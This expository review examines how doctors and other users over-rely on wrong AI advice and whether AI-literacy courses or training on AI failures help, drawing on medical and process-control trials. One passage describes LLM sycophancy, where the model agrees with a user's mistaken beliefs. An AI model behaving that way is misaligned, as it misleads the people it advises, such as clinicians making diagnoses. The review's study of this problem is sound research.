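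Researchers could measure the harm from a false green light by showing every doctor in a trial the same wrong recommendation with a green light, a red light or no light, assigned at random. The harm from each false green light would be the difference in W between the green-light and no-light groups. Multiplying that difference by how often the real light turns green on a wrong answer would show how much of the benefit from justified red lights a hospital could lose.

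## Courses in AI literacy

A doctor can use a reliability rating to decide which AI answers to check. AI-literacy training is meant to let her decide without one, by teaching her how AI systems fail.

The physicians in a 2025 trial conducted from Lahore had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to word requests to them (prompt engineering) and how to evaluate their answers critically. A doctor who knows that an LLM works by predicting the next piece of text has a reason not to treat fluent prose as evidence that an answer is correct. Better-worded requests may reduce the number of wrong answers she gets. Only the lessons on evaluation deal with what to do after the LLM has given a wrong answer.

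According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, many users don't realise how an LLM's output can be flawed. For example, its explanations can be inconsistent or may not reflect how it reached its answer. Teaching could correct such misconceptions, but it would protect patients only if doctors then responded differently to wrong answers.

### The Lahore trial

Qazi and colleagues, who later tested the traffic light, ran the trial from June to August 2025 and published it in NEJM AI in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan who took part in person or by video. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes using conventional resources and, if they wished, a recommendation from GPT-4o.

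The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see GPT-4o's six recommendations unaltered and the other half to see them with errors planted in three. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as "subtle yet clinically significant errors that should be identifiable by trained doctors". The registration required at least ten hours of instruction, including hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content, and the course lasted 20 hours.

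Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The main score was a composite like the one in the traffic-light trial. An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify* (2025), gave the final diagnosis only two points, as many as a single well-chosen next step. The researchers therefore reported the accuracy of the final diagnosis separately.

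| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures are from the preprint. The published paper gives the same 14-point difference in the main score, with a narrower confidence interval. The adjusted differences are larger than the simple gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points because they come from a statistical model.

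The averages understate the loss on the three flawed cases. Both groups got sound advice on the other three vignettes, so most of the loss presumably came from the flawed ones. If all of it did, the physicians given flawed advice would have lost about 28 points on each of those cases, and their final diagnoses would have been right about 62% of the time, compared with about 90% for the group with sound advice.

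According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If its errors had no effect on the rest, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each case with flawed advice.

All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that doctors can spend 20 hours learning about LLMs and still do much worse when the advice contains errors. It can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. The course prevented almost half the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points on the same vignettes, but none of it if they would have lost 14. The traffic light later raised the scores of doctors who had also had LLM training, which suggests that other remedies can still help doctors after training.

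### Misled by errors or deprived of help

Errors in the AI's advice could have lowered the physicians' scores by leading the physicians to abandon diagnoses they would have reached alone, or simply by leaving them without useful help on three cases. Only the first would have made them do worse than if they had worked unaided.

A rough calculation suggests the loss of good advice could explain the entire gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which 58 physicians with similar training completed up to six vignettes. Those who could consult an LLM scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points.

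If good advice was worth the same 27.5 points in the 2025 trial, a physician who spotted every planted error, discarded those recommendations and worked out the cases with conventional resources would lose 27.5 points on three of her six vignettes, or about 14 points on average. She would never have been misled, but her average loss would match the difference Qazi and colleagues found.

The close match is partly luck. Physicians with sound advice scored much higher in the 2025 trial than those with LLM access in the earlier one, so the cases, the physicians or the model probably differed. A flawed recommendation may also contain some useful findings, so physicians who spot its errors might lose fewer than 27.5 points. Some physicians were very likely misled, but the design does not fully support the preprint's conclusion that the errors lowered performance "by inducing automation bias".

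A course in AI literacy could in principle stop a hospital's doctors from being misled by an LLM, but it can't supply the right answer when the LLM fails to give it.

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what physicians would have done without the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, chosen to be difficult. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the physician couldn't see.

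When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it made the same wrong first diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. Physicians who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%, because difficult cases mislead people and AI in similar ways. Over-reliance on the visible suggestion therefore explains at most 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

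This comparison was especially important because the errors were the assistant's own, not planted. Physicians would probably make a planted error by themselves less often, so more of their agreement with it would be due to the advice. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the physician's three diagnoses was right from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

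### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised another objection in a commentary on the Lahore trial, arguing that the effect of wrong LLM advice resembles the known effect of inaccurate information from any source. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also start from it and look for findings that fit. If this happened in Lahore, the physicians' mistakes had little to do with the advice coming from a machine, and a course on how LLMs work may address the wrong problem.

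The best evidence for this view predates the common use of LLMs. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

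Both groups of doctors were far less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% answered incorrectly in both cases where the advice was wrong, and 17% answered correctly in both. Among the radiologists, 28% got both wrong and 28% got both right. The experiment had no group working without advice, so it can't rule out that some of these doctors would have made the same mistakes anyway.

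The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, yet their diagnoses were no less affected by it. This is discouraging for courses that aim to make doctors more sceptical of AI, because these radiologists were already more sceptical of AI than of a colleague, and their scepticism didn't protect them.

However, Gaube and colleagues varied only what doctors believed about the source. Their advice was also much shorter than a typical LLM answer. The LLM answer might persuade doctors more because it gives reasons for the wrong diagnosis in confident prose. Both possibilities could be true.

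To test which of the two readings is right, researchers would need to give physicians the same wrong recommendation, telling some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a senior colleague. A third group would get no recommendation. If physicians were misled equally often under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right that the source doesn't matter. If they were misled more often when the advice was labelled as ChatGPT's, that would be evidence of a specific tendency to defer to machines. To find out whether the style of LLM answers matters, the researchers could also present each error both as a brief note and as a full page of LLM prose.

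Researchers could use the same experiment to find out what a course teaches by giving the course to a random half of the physicians. Lessons about LLMs should mostly protect physicians from errors labelled as ChatGPT's. If trained physicians also resisted a colleague's errors, the course would have taught them to evaluate advice in general, which would be more useful.

### Evidence on training from clinicians and students

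Trials that randomly assign clinicians to a course or to no course appear to be rare, if they exist at all. Everyone in the earlier trial in Pakistan had also been trained, so the 27.5-point difference measures the value of access to an LLM rather than of training. The trial is still sometimes read as evidence for training, and according to its abstract it underscores "the critical need for AI education".

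A comparison with other trials weakly supports that conclusion. Cusacovich and colleagues cite an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The trained physicians in Pakistan gained a great deal, so perhaps the course taught them to make better use of correct advice. But the trials also differed in other ways, any of which could explain the contrast. The trained physicians still didn't make full use of the LLM, which scored 11.5 points higher alone than the physicians who could consult it, so more suspicion would probably not have helped them.

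By contrast, a survey-based comparison by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) presents this as evidence that AI literacy reduces over-reliance. But agreeing with the AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong, and clinicians who know a lot about machine learning may also differ from others in age, specialty or confidence.

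Medical schools have started to teach AI literacy. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26.

The students then rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy fell and those whose accuracy rose both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy didn't change. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made them more accurate. Every student had heard the lecture, so the study can't show whether it kept any of them from getting worse, or whether a different lecture would have protected more of them.

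### A short text for school students

The randomised tests of general AI teaching have mostly involved lay participants. Puppart and Aru gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. The researchers chose wrong answers that GPT-4o had produced and that looked convincing at first.

Seventeen students first read a short general introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read the same introduction followed by an explanation of how ChatGPT works, examples of its mistakes and tips for using it. They spent about four minutes on the text.

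| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (W) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right advice accepted (C) | 63.2% | 80.9% |

The 18-point fall in C was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the seven-point fall in W could easily be due to chance. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ was about 0.73 for students who read only the introduction and 0.37 for those who read the full text, while c rose from about −0.51 to −0.15. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT's answers in general, with no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

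By the break-even formula, losing 18 points of C for a seven-point improvement in W would be worthwhile only if ChatGPT were wrong in more than about 70% of cases. This calculation overstates the text's benefit, because across both groups, students solved the puzzle in only 22 of the 69 cases where they rejected wrong advice.

The students who read the full text said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations, the subject most relevant to catching errors. They took no longer to decide whether to accept its answers. Students who took longer over an answer were more likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong.

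The experiment was very small. A rough confidence interval for the difference in W runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, so the text could have provided considerable protection that the experiment failed to detect. The researchers also excluded five students who had read the full text in under 30 seconds, but didn't screen readers of the shorter text in the same way, which makes the two groups less comparable.

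Earlier experiments had more encouraging results, according to Puppart and Aru. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which would mean that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021), people relied less on wrong advice after a short text warned them that the AI performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. This text may have worked because it told readers when to be suspicious. A doctor given similar information could check an AI's advice more carefully when a patient is unlike those in its training data, provided that she can recognise such patients.

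### Longer and more practical lessons

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Pupils learned how LLMs produce text and why it can be wrong, discussed common faults in LLM answers, and then practised improving prompts and judging the responses. Two days later they solved six science problems with the help of a chatbot. A control group did the same without the workshop.

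Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers, but the researchers didn't tell the pupils this. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, but this difference was not significant. When they used a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group, and their final scores were modestly higher.

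This is a better result than the Estonian students' because the pupils became more critical mainly of weak prompts. But the difference between the effects on weak and good prompts was not itself significant. The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomising individual pupils, and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

A weak prompt is also easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis. A pupil can find what a prompt is missing by comparing it with the exercise sheet, but a doctor has to check a diagnosis against her own medical knowledge, which AI courses do little to improve.

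Self-reported learning is an even weaker guide to whether a course protects anyone. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment with 274 American adults, some of whom took an interactive lesson in which they played an LLM in training. Those who took it rated their AI literacy higher afterwards than the control group did (55.2 points against 51.4). Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the lesson had no detectable effect on trust. A hospital that asks staff whether they found a course informative might also get good ratings even if the course doesn't change what they do.

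### Better prompts

Lessons on prompting could help even if doctors never became better at spotting errors, because a well-worded prompt might produce fewer errors. This benefit was unlikely to appear in the Lahore trial, because the researchers had planted the errors in the recommendations and no prompt could have removed them.

Users are a common source of errors. LLMs tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with what a user seems to believe even when it is wrong. A doctor who asks whether a patient's chest pain could be heartburn might get an answer that favors heartburn more than if she had listed the symptoms and asked for possible causes.

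Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether teaching could reduce this problem. They recruited 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and gave a final answer, twice before the training and twice after. Everyone watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on writing prompts, while the other 32 were taught to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

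People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, as one would expect if GPT-4o picked up their mistakes. After participants took the training on sycophancy, GPT-4o was less likely to put a wrong item exactly where the participant had put it. But it repeated wrong items about as often as before, and the training made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people's final rankings.

Both groups watched the first video, so Koyuturk and colleagues can't tell what effect general AI literacy had. Their result suggests that extra lessons on one known fault of LLMs can change the advice slightly without improving decisions. However, with about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

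### What a trial of a course would take

A hospital could run the missing trial while it introduces a course. Few hospitals can train everyone at once, so it could randomly choose who takes the course first, then test both groups before the second group starts. Each doctor would judge some cases with correct AI advice, some with wrong advice and some with none, and the hospital would report the results for each condition separately.

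If doctors varied as much in W as the Estonian students did, and each received four wrong recommendations, detecting a ten-point reduction would take about 130 doctors in each group. Giving each doctor more wrong recommendations would reduce that number but also make the AI look less reliable than it is.

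## Training on cases where the AI failed

In failure-exposure training, a radiologist might read 40 mammograms marked by AI software, including several with cancers the software left unmarked, and learn the right answer after each one. Unlike a lecture on AI errors, this exercise shows her that she also misses cancers when she reads with the software.

A clinician who practises on cases where the AI failed might come to trust the software less overall, get into the habit of checking its output against the image, or learn where it tends to fail, for example in dense tissue. All three changes should help with errors like those she practised on, but their effects should differ when she meets new kinds of error or correct advice.

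| What she gains | Errors like those in training | New kinds of error | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trust | Accepts fewer | Accepts fewer | Accepts less of it |
| A habit of checking | Catches those that a check reveals | Catches those that the same check reveals | Accepts it, but more slowly |
| A picture of where the AI fails | Catches many | Gets no help, and may do worse if she relaxes | Accepts it, except in cases that look like the failures |

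In signal detection theory, lower trust only moves the criterion, which is how readily people accept the AI's advice. Useful checks and an accurate picture of the AI's failures raise d′, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Most of the experiments that help separate these effects took place in simulated control rooms and cockpits, usually with students.

### Missed faults on a simulated spacecraft

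*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who had experienced an automated aid's failures with people who had only been told about them. The 24 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and listed the repair steps.

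The students could check the aid against raw readings such as tank levels and flow rates, which were enough to show whether it was right. But each reading appeared only after a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, and the students also had two small side tasks to attend to.

All the students learned to find and repair faults by hand before using the aid. The researchers then told them that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid caught all ten faults during practice. For the other half, it missed two, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they noticed. Because both groups got the warning, the experiment measures how much experiencing failures adds to a warning.

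In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It later missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Met missed faults in training | Only told about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
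| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to about two of 11 students and eight of ten. The groups are tiny, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance (p < 0.01). The result also counts against general warnings, because the eight students who overlooked the fault had been told to expect this.

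By the second missed fault, the warned students did almost as well as the trained ones, apparently because they had now experienced one real failure. The result is less encouraging for medicine, because clinicians seldom get such quick feedback.

The training did not reduce the other kind of error, which was following a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Students whose training had included faults that the aid missed checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did, and about three quarters of each group followed the wrong one. The experiment had too few students to rule out a difference of 30 percentage points, but other experiments had similar results.

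Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) in which the aid gave trainees wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. The reported benefit is more thorough checking, which does not necessarily mean fewer wrong repairs.

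In another process-control experiment, 45 people practised for three and a half hours with an aid that worked perfectly, one that missed faults or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later they faced both kinds of failure. Those who had practised with the aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

Lower overall trust in the aid or a general habit of checking can't easily explain these results, because either should have helped with both kinds of failure. The students seem to have formed a rough idea of the aid's weaknesses by learning which of its functions could fail.

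If radiologists learn in the same way, practising on false marks would make them check marks more carefully but not unmarked images. The performance of the NHS readers in Taib and colleagues' study fell most when the AI failed to mark a cancer, so training would have to include those cases. LLMs can also fail in more than one way, and a doctor who has practised on wrong diagnoses may not be ready for a sensible list of diagnoses that leaves out the right one.

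### How long one failure lasts

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a newer version of the simulation to study how trust and checking change after a failure. The participants were 88 engineering students who had passed a test in finding faults by hand. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

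For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave every student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The early failure happened during use rather than training, but a trainer could easily stage one.

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the AI fail early on followed its final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). Reichenbach and colleagues report this difference as significant at p < 0.03. An exact test is more suitable with only 11 errors in total, and it gives a p-value of about 0.05. The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

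Among the students who worked with the aid for longest, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. Over the whole session, they looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had seen no early failure.

The checking looks more like a habit than a sign of lower trust, because the students kept checking the aid after they had come to trust it again. This is probably the best result a trainer could hope for, since someone who trusts the software and still checks it can keep accepting its correct advice.

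However, the gap in checking was only five percentage points, and both groups checked far more than the students in the 2008 experiment. The final failure was also of the same kind as the early one, so the experiment can't show whether the habit would have helped with a missed fault. The published results don't include how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it is unknown whether the training reduced right-advice acceptance (C).

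Checking didn't always work either. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had looked at all of them, but four could not correctly report what they had seen, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a low one. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

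Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A trainer who counts clicks or eye movements would record those students as careful. Training would have to make students practice interpreting the evidence as well as opening it, perhaps by asking them to write down what they see before they accept the advice.

### Explaining the errors instead of showing them

Researchers in aviation tried the simpler approach of explaining automation bias to trainees without having them practise on the errors. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events on a map and a set of gauges, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always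 right.

The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, and first learned that people rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Wrong-advice acceptance (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 | 64% |
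| Told that they must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Told that they must check, and taught about automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The lesson on automation bias worked significantly better than either of the other instructions. This is one of the clearer successes for telling people about errors, although students who had the lesson still followed more than two in five wrong automated instructions while the right answer was on their screen. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with each automated instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference.

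None of the training reduced omission errors. Participants failed to respond to an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, even though the lesson had explicitly covered this kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), which appears to be the journal version of the experiment, reports the same pattern.

Perhaps an explanation helps only when something prompts people to use it. A wrong instruction can prompt the pilot to check the gauge, but nothing prompts her when the aid fails to announce an event. Similarly, Kunar and Watson's strong warning about CAD did not measurably help people find unmarked cancers. In the spacecraft simulation, however, students who had experienced missed faults watched the readings more closely while the aid was silent. Practice might therefore help people catch missed events when explanations don't, though nobody has compared the two in the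 same task with radiologists.

The success with students did not carry over to professionals. In *Aircrews and automation bias*, Mosier (2001) gave professional aircrews explicit training about automation bias and prompts to verify, but neither had a detectable effect. Experienced pilots may already have known what the training taught, or students in a laboratory may follow new instructions more faithfully than crews with established routines.

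Another experiment in Skitka's report suggests that distrust alone gives weak protection. Forty students worked with the aid and forty without it. Afterwards, those with the aid estimated that its instructions had been right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they had followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, and they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Some may have become distrustful only towards the end, but overrating the aid does not explain the group's errors.

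In the spacecraft experiments, experiencing an automation failure substantially reduced later errors of the same kind. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means eliminate, but too pessimistic as a summary of these experiments.

### Radiologists who had seen the AI's predictions

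Hospitals already give radiologists some practice with new software, but usually on ordinary examples. An experiment with 140 radiologists shows how much harm an AI's errors can still do after such practice.

Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's performance, watched a demonstration, answered questions to show they understood the instructions, and worked through practice cases with example predictions from the same AI. They then estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays with and without the AI's estimates. The researchers treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the truth and measured how far each estimate was from it on a scale from 0 to 100.

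| Distance of the AI's estimate from the truth | Effect of seeing it on the radiologists' estimates |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points closer to the truth |
| 20 to 40 points | 1.5 points further away |
| 40 to 60 points | 3.6 points further away |
| 60 to 80 points | 6.6 points further away |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 points further away |

The last figure is based on only 371 estimates, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 24 points, but the pattern across the rows is clear. The radiologists failed to discard the AI's worst estimates, which should have been the easiest to recognise. Overall, earlier experience with AI tools made no significant difference to how much a radiologist gained from AI assistance.

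The experiment shows that a great deal of harm remains even when radiologists are generally familiar with a system's output, and a better course might prevent some of it. It doesn't show that the introduction failed, because every radiologist had it and the losses might have been larger without it. The introduction also wasn't failure-exposure training in the full sense, since nothing suggests that the researchers picked the practice cases to display the AI's mistakes.

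Pesapane has proposed teaching from cases where reader and software disagree, but no published trial up to autumn 2026 seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to practise on an AI's errors. A good test would need three groups of radiologists. One would practise on cases the software got wrong, one would spend the same time on cases it got right, and one would get no practice. The second group matters because reading 40 mammograms with feedback could make anyone a better reader, whether or not the software got those cases right.

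The researchers would then test everyone on errors like those in training, errors of a different kind, and correct output. If the trained radiologists improved only on the familiar errors, they would have learned what those failures look like. If they improved on both kinds of error without rejecting more correct output, they would probably have learned to check the AI's output. If they rejected more output of every kind, correct or not, they would only have become more suspicious of the AI.

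### Which cases to teach

Clinicians seem to want to know where an AI fails. Cai and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists asked for the system's known strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to do best, and whether it leaned towards more or less severe diagnoses. They compared this to knowing the habits of a colleague they ask for a second opinion. The interviews suggest that few pathologists would object to getting this information, but they don't show whether it would help them catch more errors.

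Nobody can study all of an AI's errors, so somebody has to choose which ones to teach. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) developed a way of choosing teaching cases by computer. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take a set of cases with known answers. For each one, estimate whether the AI is right, whether a person working alone would be right, and whether that person currently relies on the AI.
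2. Treat every case as a possible lesson. Assume that a learner who studies it will apply the lesson to similar cases and to no others.
3. Count how many decisions on those similar cases would improve, and pick the lesson with the largest gain.
4. Update the estimate of how the learner now behaves, and repeat until the training is full.

An invented set of 1,000 chest X-rays shows what the method would select.

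| Type of X-ray | Number | AI right | Radiologist right alone | What she does now | Extra correct answers after the right lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible faint nodule | 200 | 90% | 70% | Ignores the AI | 40 |
| Taken at the bedside | 100 | 60% | 80% | Follows the AI | 20 |
| All others | 700 | 95% | 90% | Follows the AI | 0 |

The computer would first pick an X-ray with a possible nodule on which the AI was right, because the radiologist loses most by ignoring its advice there. The second lesson would be a case the AI got wrong. A course built entirely from failures would leave out the more valuable lesson and might make her ignore the AI's advice about nodules more firmly than before.

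Mozannar and his co-authors tested their method on online workers who answered questions about written passages with an AI's help. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples did better, but the lessons may not be the reason, because those workers may have been better at the task anyway. In a later version from 2023, an LLM put each lesson into words. This version helped people looking for traffic lights in poor-quality images, but not people answering multiple-choice questions.

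For a hospital, the hardest part would be finding types of case that a radiologist can recognise. She can see that an X-ray was taken at the bedside, but a computer may group images by features that mean nothing to her, and even a true lesson about such a group would be useless. The hospital would also need to know how well its radiologists do without the AI on each type of case, which few departments measure. Software with a 5% error rate makes only 50 errors on 1,000 images, too few to reveal many separate weaknesses.

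### When early failures put people off

Training clinicians on cases where the AI failed could make them reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite work by Nourani and colleagues in which people followed an AI's advice less after seeing it fail from the beginning. They also cite Dietvorst and colleagues for the risk that a bad first impression makes people too reluctant to use AI. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called this reluctance algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

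Suppose practice on AI errors lowers the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow (W) from 40% to 20%, but also lowers the share of correct advice they follow (C) from 95% to 90%. By the break-even formula, the training reduces total mistakes only if the AI is wrong in more than one case in five. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the training would prevent ten mistakes in 1,000 yes/no cases and cause about 48.

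Part of this loss would come from the mix of cases. If half the practice cases are failures, a radiologist might reasonably conclude that the software is wrong half the time. A trainer can tell her that errors are overrepresented and give her the real rate, but she would then have to weigh that number against what she has just seen. Adding correct cases would give her a more accurate impression but make the course longer. Even in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid missed a fifth of the faults in training, far more than anyone would tolerate in a real life-support system.

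The aversion may not last. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students' trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, while the extra checking continued. A radiologist in a screening programme would see 20 correct outputs within a few hours. If her acceptance of correct advice recovered as quickly as the students' trust did, the aversion would do little harm. Nobody has directly measured how quickly acceptance recovers, since the experiment measured trust with a ten-point rating scale, not by counting accepted diagnoses.

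First impressions may also have affected the results of the experiments on wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues, like Vicente and Matute, gave no wrong advice in the first ten cases. Participants might have followed fewer of the later errors if they had seen the AI fail early.

How much aversion matters depends on how much clinicians already trust the AI. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study trusted the system far more than themselves, so they could have lost some of that trust without harm. The dermatology physicians who used CORA already rejected too many of its correct answers, and a session on its failures could have made them reject even more.

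### Lessons that expire

What clinicians learn about where an AI fails may no longer hold after an update. In the invented example, the radiologist learned to overrule the AI on bedside X-rays, where it was right 60% of the time and she was right 80% of the time. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on these images to 92%. Overruling it, which used to give her 20 more correct answers in every 100, now gives her 12 fewer. She has no way of noticing the change because the screen looks the same.

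The update might also introduce a weakness that her training did not cover. The students who practised on faults the aid missed, and then followed its wrong diagnosis, had not been trained on that second weakness either, although their aid had it from the start.

Checking habits are less likely than a list of the AI's weaknesses to become outdated when the software is updated. If a radiologist has learned to search the whole image before looking at the AI's marks, an update doesn't make that habit wrong, though it may make it more or less worth the time. This is a reason for hospitals to build training around a checking routine and use the current version's failures as exercises, instead of asking staff to memorise a list of weaknesses.

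New training cases are slow to collect in screening. With the error rates in the earlier screening example, a hospital would have to follow up about 36,000 unflagged people to gather 20 missed cancers, and it would learn of many of them only after the software had changed. An archive of old mammograms with known outcomes would solve much of this problem. The hospital could run each new version of the software on the archive and find the cancers it misses before any radiologist starts using it.

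## Knowing that AI errs and spotting the error

A radiologist may finish her training knowing that her software is wrong about one mammogram in five. When she opens the next image, she has to judge whether the software is wrong about that one, and she may have no idea even if she knows the error rate exactly.

### From a rate to a case

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, connects the two:

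odds that this output is wrong = odds that any output is wrong × (how often wrong outputs look like this ÷ how often right outputs look like this)

The first term on the right is the error rate written as odds, so if 20% of outputs are wrong, it is 1 to 4. The term in brackets depends on the case. Suppose the software highlights the part of the image that most influenced its result, and the highlighted part is irrelevant in 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. An irrelevant highlight is then 12 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. Seeing one raises the odds that the output is wrong from 1 to 4 to 12 to 4, or a 75% chance.

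| What the radiologist can see | Chance that this output is wrong, if 20% are | Chance that this output is wrong, if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that separates wrong outputs from right ones | 20% | 1% |
| An irrelevant highlight | 75% | 11% |
| A relevant highlight | 10% | 0.4% |

In the top row, every output is equally likely to be wrong, so she has no reason to treat any of them differently. Whether she accepts them all, rejects them all or rejects some at random, she will on average accept the same share of wrong advice (W) as of right advice (C), and d′ will be zero. For a yes/no question where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her best choice is to accept everything, as long as the software is right more than half the time. If she is told that 20% of outputs are wrong, her best response would therefore be to accept every output, including the wrong ones.

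Knowing the software's error rate still helps when a clinician sees a visible sign of a mistake, because the rate determines how much that sign should worry her. An irrelevant highlight justifies overruling software that is wrong 20% of the time, but only a closer look at software that is wrong 1% of the time.

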